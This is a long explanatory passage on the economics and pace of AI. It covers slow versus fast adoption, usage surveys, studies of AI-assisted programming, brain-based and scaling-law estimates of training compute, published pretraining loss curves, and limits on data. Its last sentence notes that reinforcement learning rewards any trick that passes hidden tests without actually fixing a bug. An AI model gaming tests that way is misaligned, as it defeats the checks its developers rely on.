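A lag of several months matters less for work that an older model can already do. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects open-weight models to take a growing share of repetitive jobs, such as routine office processes. He thinks closed developers may pull ahead elsewhere by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company that only publishes weights does not receive. Lambert thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. A developer that gives its model away still has to pay for the next one, and the companies that run the free model for customers do not have to share what they earn.

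## The view that ordinary use will lag the technology by years

Some researchers accept that AI may soon be capable and cheap but still expect it to take decades to transform ordinary work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. The two Princeton computer scientists use "normal" to mean that AI will change society only as fast as people, firms and laws can adapt to it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not imply that AI will matter little.

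Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Many readers became more sympathetic to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these readers had misunderstood it, and wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a breakthrough the next day should not count against their view either. By that standard, the capabilities of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra do not refute the prediction. The relevant evidence is how quickly people start using such systems and what they gain from using them.

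### Where the delays come from

In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to everyday use into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps users | Capable models are not yet reliable |
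| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People take time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A model can do well on benchmarks and still make a poor product. Language models passed the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Where mistakes are dangerous, buyers also want evidence of safety, which takes time to collect. Users' habits slow adoption too. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

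Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models will not remove such obstacles, even if AI learns to improve its own design, because the obstacles lie outside the model. Slow adoption may also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that models have learned what they can from the internet and now need to learn by doing, which requires people to use them.

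Narayanan's example of a job that survived is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He does not think radiology survived because radiologists have some known skill that AI lacks.

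### Electric motors in factories

The usual precedent is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Before electricity, a factory's steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who bought an electric motor often used it to turn the same shaft and changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant redesigning the factory, and owners had little reason to scrap one that still worked.

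DeLong writes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, dates from the 1870s and that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it. By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half some two decades later. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, electricity's effect on productivity did not appear in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, and resistance to change was not the reason.

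Some inventions raise productivity without any such redesign. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the dynamo with the light bulb, which raised productivity as people bought it and stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. If AI is partly like the light bulb, some of its benefits should come quickly.

Electricity also needed power stations and wiring, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer already on their desk. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Roodman and Emberson of Epoch AI found the cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year, far more steeply than the price of electricity did between 1892 and 1973. David's history of electrification is therefore better evidence about how long firms take to reorganise than about how soon people will try a new tool.

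### Self-driving cars

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. Google began its own self-driving project in 2009, which later became Waymo. Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in 2018 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip. By April 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, about five times as many as in May 2024.

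Part of the difficulty was proving that the cars were safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would still have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without one, because *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles with no fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse than human drivers. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites a 2016 paper on this problem, which argues that regulators will need other measures. He also quotes a critic who points out that a drug company cannot skip trial rules by saying that cancer patients would die anyway.

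For most of those 25 years nobody had a car that could drive safely by itself, so regulators had little to hold up. In *Autonomous Now*, a 2023 report for the Manhattan Institute, McGillis nonetheless blamed policy barriers for delaying the cars. The history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is a gap between a demonstration and a dependable product. It supports their view of adoption less, since passengers took to the service quickly once it worked.

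### How fast people have taken up AI

People have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electric motors. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that the share of American adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The March figure comes from a survey of 2,021 adults that Epoch AI (2026) and the polling company Ipsos ran on 3–5 March, using a panel recruited from a random sample of addresses. A sample of that size has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, far less than the 11-point rise.

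The comparison can't be extended into the autumn because Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which surveyed 2,015 adults on 9–11 October, changed the top answer to "5 or more days".

The level of use is less certain than the trend. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 24% in February, three times Epoch AI's figure for March. Pew asked how often people use chatbots, while Epoch AI asked about the previous week, and some people who call themselves daily users may skip several days. In Pew's survey, 51% did not use chatbots. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) puts weekly use higher, at 52% in February and 65% in May.

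Use at work is also common but often light. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February. Half used AI in their jobs, up from 21% in mid-2023, but only 13% used it daily.

Hours of use matter more than the number of users. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people got about a quarter more done while using AI:

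3.5% of hours × 25% = 0.875%.

At that rate, a 10% gain in productivity would require people to use AI for 40% of their working hours. The estimate predates the 2026 surveys, and it is harder to apply to agents that work unattended, because they can produce something while their user does another task.

Trust has also lagged behind use. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, which draws on a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, reports that 35% of households used AI to find information but only 14% of people trusted the information it provided.

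### What programmers have produced with it

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they are added to the main program.

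The company succeeded in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three months of activity, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not achieve this by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept rising with use.

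AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they adopted AI with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same, and estimated an increase of 46%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limits on its use, so most firms should expect a smaller increase.

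Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Programmers did not have to undo changes any more often than before. But He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further towards the customer. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three kinds of tool studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

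| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them.

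Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. If *X* is the code that AI helps to write, *H* is the human effort that has to follow, and the two have equal weight (chosen here for simplicity), then output is

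*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. Raising *X* to 2.8 increases *Y* to 1.24, but even an infinite *X* would increase it only to 1.26. Once code is plentiful, writing more of it achieves almost nothing unless the human steps also speed up.

These results also have limits. The developers did not adopt the tools at random, although the researchers found no difference in trends between the two groups beforehand and ran placebo tests on coding tools without AI. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Their data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use, some of which may have improved a great deal.

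The two studies differ on whether better models help immediately. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches. The study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after any of three launches, but few developers were still working without AI by then, so a gain could easily have gone undetected.

### The case for a shorter lag

Critics of this view say AI can remove many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. A firm can install an AI system as software, without new buildings or wiring, and the developer can improve it for every customer overnight. One such update led ordinary ChatGPT users to reasoning models.

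AI can also help with its own adoption, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. An agent can connect old databases, convert records, write training material and answer employees' questions about the new system. The company that He and colleagues studied had too few code reviewers, and within months AI was reviewing most of the code.

The boldest argument against a long lag is that AI will replace whole workers. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that joins a company much as a new remote employee does. Companies already know how to give an employee a login, a manager and a list of duties, so they would not need to redesign the workplace first. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects to Narayanan's comparison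 of AI with the internet because the internet did not automate whole occupations. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions.

In the formula above, such a system would increase *H* as well as *X*. If both doubled, output would double and the bottleneck would disappear. The dispute is therefore largely about whether some necessary step will still need a person. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that one will, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. A drop-in worker might also need a person to answer for its mistakes, or permission to see confidential records. New firms could avoid some of these problems by organising around AI from the start, but their customers and regulators would still have to accept the result.

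The software studies partly support both sides. Doubling output in ten months is very fast compared with electrification, even if AI caused only part of the increase. But AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. Newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason, but the pattern resembles that of new and old factories.

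There would be evidence for a long lag if, for several more years, AI use and coding activity grew much faster than the release, sale or use of new software, even as models improved. The evidence would be stronger if older firms gained little until they reorganised. Widespread daily use would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view if it took up few working hours.

If the lag were shorter, releases and the use of new software would begin to catch up with coding activity, and old firms would gain about as much as new ones. The strongest evidence would come from firms outside software that gave an agent a departing employee's duties, changed little else, and found a year later that the work was still getting done.

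## How much computing it takes to train one

Outsiders have tried harder to estimate the final training run than any other part of a model's fixed cost. Until about 2023, no system was close enough to AGI to serve as a guide, so forecasters based their estimates on the human brain. Their central estimates were at least a billion times the amount of computing that Anthropic now reports for most of its recent models.

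### Estimates from the brain

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known of these estimates in *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" system, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each "anchor" is a biological quantity that might indicate the answer.

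The lowest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rate that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The highest estimate is the computing that all animals' nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave little weight to this estimate or to the one based on a child's learning, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and engineers do not have to search as blindly as evolution did.

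Most of the weight went to estimates in between, which start with a model that does about as much computing per second as a brain. The training run then takes

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The seconds per example are the "horizon", the time a model has to work before its performance can be judged. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but a business decision may take months to prove right or wrong. Suppose a model does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁵ examples. Training it would take 10³¹ FLOP with a one-second horizon and 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP with a one-hour horizon. Cotra did not know which horizon was right and spread the probability across short, medium and long ones. The median of the combined estimate was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.

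*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses Cotra's data for a shorter calculation. It starts from Carlsmith's full range for one second of brain activity, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, and assumes that a model uses 10 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. A model that did a brain-second of computing each time it ran would therefore need 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. The estimate roughly doubles this, because training a somewhat larger model for a shorter time reaches the same performance with less computing. These are upper bounds, since most tasks probably use only a small part of the brain. The paper also estimates that the largest training runs of the next 20 to 50 years will use 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP and cost $1 billion to $100 billion each. It gives the resulting models a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the tasks that are hardest to train for.

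Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) builds on Cotra's report. Davidson's best guess is that training a system able to do every cognitive task in the economy would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2022. A system able to do a fifth of those tasks would take 10³² FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much. His model takes the 10³⁶ figure as an input, without testing it, and simulates how spending grows and chips and methods improve as AI does more of the research.

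### Scaling laws

To estimate the number of examples, all three works rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They found that

*L* = [(*A*/*N*)^(*p*/*q*) + *B*/*D*]^*q*.

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. With unlimited text the second term disappears, leaving *L* = (*A*/*N*)^*p*. They put *p* at about 0.076, so each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%.

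Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6*ND* in total. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, therefore took

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A developer with a fixed computing budget can halve the model's size and double the amount of training text, or do the reverse. The developer can use the scaling law to find the split that gives the lowest loss. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* calculates that the best size for GPT-3's budget was 127 billion parameters, close to the size OpenAI chose.

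OpenAI had used that scaling law as a guide, so the match is unsurprising. The law turned out to overestimate the best model size. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers do better with about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. By that rule, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. A model ten times as large also needs ten times as much text, so training it takes 100 times as much computing.

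### What Anthropic's models took

Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and in December 2026 both disclosed information about its training runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. McCandlish added that outsiders tend to overestimate the computing Anthropic uses.

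The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from McCandlish. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, which Anthropic did not name. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, replied in the thread that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could all have taken more computing. This guess matters because Fable 5.2 is the model that nearly passes Mollick's test. Nesov used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working assumption for the original Fable 5. The disclosure also leaves out models that Anthropic has not released.

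10²⁶ FLOP costs less than one might think. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a large run might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At a rent of $2 an hour, the run takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

which cost about $140 million. With 25,000 chips it would last just under four months. Earlier information from Anthropic fits this price. Willison (2025) reported that the company had described Claude Sonnet 3.7 as smaller than a 10²⁶ FLOP model and put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. At the same rates, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

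The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. A chip like the H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but both kinds of operation count equally in a FLOP total. The rent also leaves out staff, failed runs and research compute. But even Nesov's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $420 million, far less than Barak's 2022 estimate of $50 billion for a system that could replace many remote workers. A cost of $140 million spread over a billion tasks adds 14 cents to each.

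Cotra's 10³⁵ FLOP would cost $140 quadrillion at these rates, more than a thousand times the world's annual economic output. Nobody expected a developer to pay that much, because methods would improve in the meantime.

### How much more efficient training has become

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure it by finding how much compute a newer method needs to match an older model's performance. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs. The compute needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year. Researchers have found similar rates for language models, though over a shorter period.

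In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated a faster rate, about sixfold a year. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, because developers drop a benchmark once it becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues therefore placed all the models on one scale. They assumed that a model of ability *C* scores

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *d*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *d*, where *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests to fit all these numbers at once. The researchers could then ask how much less compute a later model took than an earlier one of the same ability.

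This method requires knowing how much compute each model took, and outsiders have to guess this for closed models. Nesov's revised estimate for one group of Claude models is about a quarter of the earlier one. If the later model in a two-year comparison took a quarter of the assumed compute, the factor by which efficiency rose each year would be twice what the researchers thought. But if training on benchmark-like material inflated the scores, the gain would look too large.

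The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. If efficiency grew sixfold a year over the same period, it would account for 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress comes from algorithms. Kaplan also says algorithms have dominated that progress.

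Some of these gains exist only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A small laboratory would gain little from an improvement that saves a large company most of its computing bill.

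The size of the measured gain therefore depends on how a company does the comparison. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If it calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the gain looks a little over threefold. If it instead tries the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, it might find that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks that companies compare methods every few months and that little of the measured gain therefore comes from larger runs. Comparisons across many years could overstate what a developer with a fixed budget has gained.

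### What the loss curves show

Two companies have now published a more direct record of how pretraining has improved. The measure is the loss that scaling laws predict. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. A model reads a passage and gives a probability for each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

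*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses because he wants AI companies to adopt the measure and base shared safety standards on it. OpenAI measured them on its own code, which it had kept out of the models' training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. The four models' typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the correct token were therefore about 37%, 40%, 47% and 48%. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

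Most of the improvement came in 2026. At METR, where Cotra now works, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speedup as roughly four to ten times.

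One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little change in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the line is steep because the company was using up a backlog, and it should flatten.

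The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of the measurement, as Ord suspects. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A token that covers more text is harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, the models may have improved more than the flat stretch suggests.

In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve supports the idea of a backlog. Its losses are lower than OpenAI's, but the two companies used different text, so only the trends are comparable.

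| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.02 a year. From Mythos Preview to the strongest internal model, it fell about twice as fast, though part of the difference comes from comparing an unreleased model with released ones. The best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237 and achieves only about half of that drop. These figures show nothing like OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration. However, seven months is a short period, and a single new model could change this conclusion.

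Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1. O1's higher score comes largely from reinforcement learning.

ECI scores don't show an improvement as large as the faster fall in the losses of OpenAI's models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Until someone explains the gap, the steep fall in loss is weak evidence of an equally steep rise in useful ability. The fall is also hard to convert into FLOP. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training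 compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one.

### Why the early estimates were so high

Six years of sixfold gains reduce compute requirements by a factor of 6⁶, or about 47,000. Cotra's median becomes

10³⁵ / 6⁶ ≈ 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP,

which is still 20,000 times as much as 10²⁶ and would cost about $3 trillion. The estimate may have been too high to begin with, efficiency may have risen faster than sixfold, or today's models may fall short of the system Cotra had in mind.

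Faster efficiency gains alone cannot explain the gap. Compute requirements would have had to fall almost 32-fold every year to get from 10³⁵ to 10²⁶ in six years. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains within AI companies, but that rate would only have brought 10³⁵ down to 10²⁹, which is still a thousand times too high. OpenAI's recent progress may have been faster, but it covers less than one of the six years.

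There is better evidence that the estimate started from too large a model. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* put the upper bound on a brain-equivalent model at between 2 trillion and 20,000 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the few very large models of known size, has 2.8 trillion, near the bottom of that range. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 200 trillion, about 70 times as many. By the Chinchilla rule, a model 70 times as large takes about 5,000 times as much compute to train.

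The assumed horizon may also have been too long. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, and that learning has carried over to tasks that last hours or days. Developers use longer tasks in reinforcement learning, but the Claude totals include that stage and most are still below 10²⁶. In the worked example above, a one-hour horizon requires 3,600 times as much computing as a one-second horizon. Correcting either assumption would shrink the gap from 20,000-fold to about four- to sixfold.

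These corrections matter less if today's models fall short of the transformative system Cotra described. Such a system could presumably run a business without help, and Mollick does not think current AI can do so consistently. Davidson guessed that a system able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks would need one ten-thousandth as much compute as one that could do them all. If Fable 5.2 is at that earlier stage, the estimate for it falls from 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10²⁶, about what a frontier model seems to take. Cotra's estimate would then be roughly right, and training the full system with today's methods would still cost trillions of dollars.

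But the same step does not close the gap for Davidson's own figures. They put the requirement for a fifth of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP in 2022, and four years of sixfold annual gains reduce that to about 8 × 10²⁸, which is still 800 times 10²⁶. The factor of 10,000 was also a guess, whereas Kimi K3's size is known. Most likely, therefore, the brain-based estimates were too high, the difference in definition explains some of the gap, and unusually fast efficiency gains explain less of it. No one can properly separate these explanations until a developer trains a system that meets Cotra's definition and discloses how much computing it took.

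Today's training runs are well inside the range that Cotra considered possible. After six years of better methods, 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve what would have taken about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020. That 2020 equivalent is far more than the computing done in a human lifetime and far less than that done over the course of evolution.

### How large runs could get by 2030

The size of future training runs depends on how many chips a developer can get, how much electricity it can supply and how much it is willing to pay. The table assumes H100 chips running for 100 days at the rates used above, with each chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

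| Training run | Chips | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | $1.4 billion |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million | 4 gigawatts | $14 billion |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 29 million | 40 gigawatts | $140 billion |

Forty gigawatts is more than Britain's average electricity use. A run would need less power if the developer used newer chips, which do the same work with less power, or let it last longer than 100 days. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected power to be the tightest limit, since a single site might get only 1 to 5 gigawatts, though a developer could use more by spreading a run over several sites with fast connections between them. The next tightest limit was chip production, which was constrained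 by the supply of chip-packaging equipment and fast memory.

Extrapolating the trend of the past decade gives a similar size. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Three years of growth at fourfold a year would bring the largest runs to about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

Funding may limit training runs before the power supply does. Computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, the price of a 10²⁹ FLOP run would fall from $140 billion to about $28 billion in four years. A developer would need to expect at least that much extra revenue from the model, before counting other costs. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would multiply it by 39, and investors may not be willing to finance such an increase.

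Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Companies may also choose to delay or limit pretraining. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that such a cap would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be riskier. The cap also would not stop progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that their ECI scores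 still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave similarly, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

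## Data, experiments and engineering effort

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this figure left out earlier research and trial runs, but many people took it as the cost of creating the model. The $140 million estimated above for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves out the same things. A developer also has to pay for data and staff, and all of these costs are part of *F*, the developer's fixed cost.

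### Training data

For years the main worry about data was that developers would run out of text. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that good text would probably run out before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for using good text more than once. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, the largest would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

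That period has begun, and models are still improving, partly because most training runs are too small to need all the available text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, which is 6% of the stock. The whole stock would be enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need nearly 580 trillion tokens. Developers who train a smaller model on more text, to make it cheaper to run, would reach the limit sooner.

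The choice of text matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. If so, a rival who knew every published training method could still lack much of what makes a good model. The estimates are very uncertain, since relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change them almost tenfold.

Developers also use existing models to write new training text. Microsoft made about 400 billion tokens of this synthetic text for its Phi-4 model in 2024. It is cheap to produce, since at a price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million. Keeping the quality high is harder. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models get worse when each generation trains on the output of the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that year that developers can largely avoid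 this by adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text. Synthetic text works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer before a model trains on it.

Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks than on text. To teach a model to repair software, a developer can take a real program as it was before somebody fixed a bug, give the model a copy and the tools to change it, and run tests the model cannot see. The copy, tools and tests together are called an environment. Building one takes skilled work, because training will reward any trick that passes the tests without fixing the bug.

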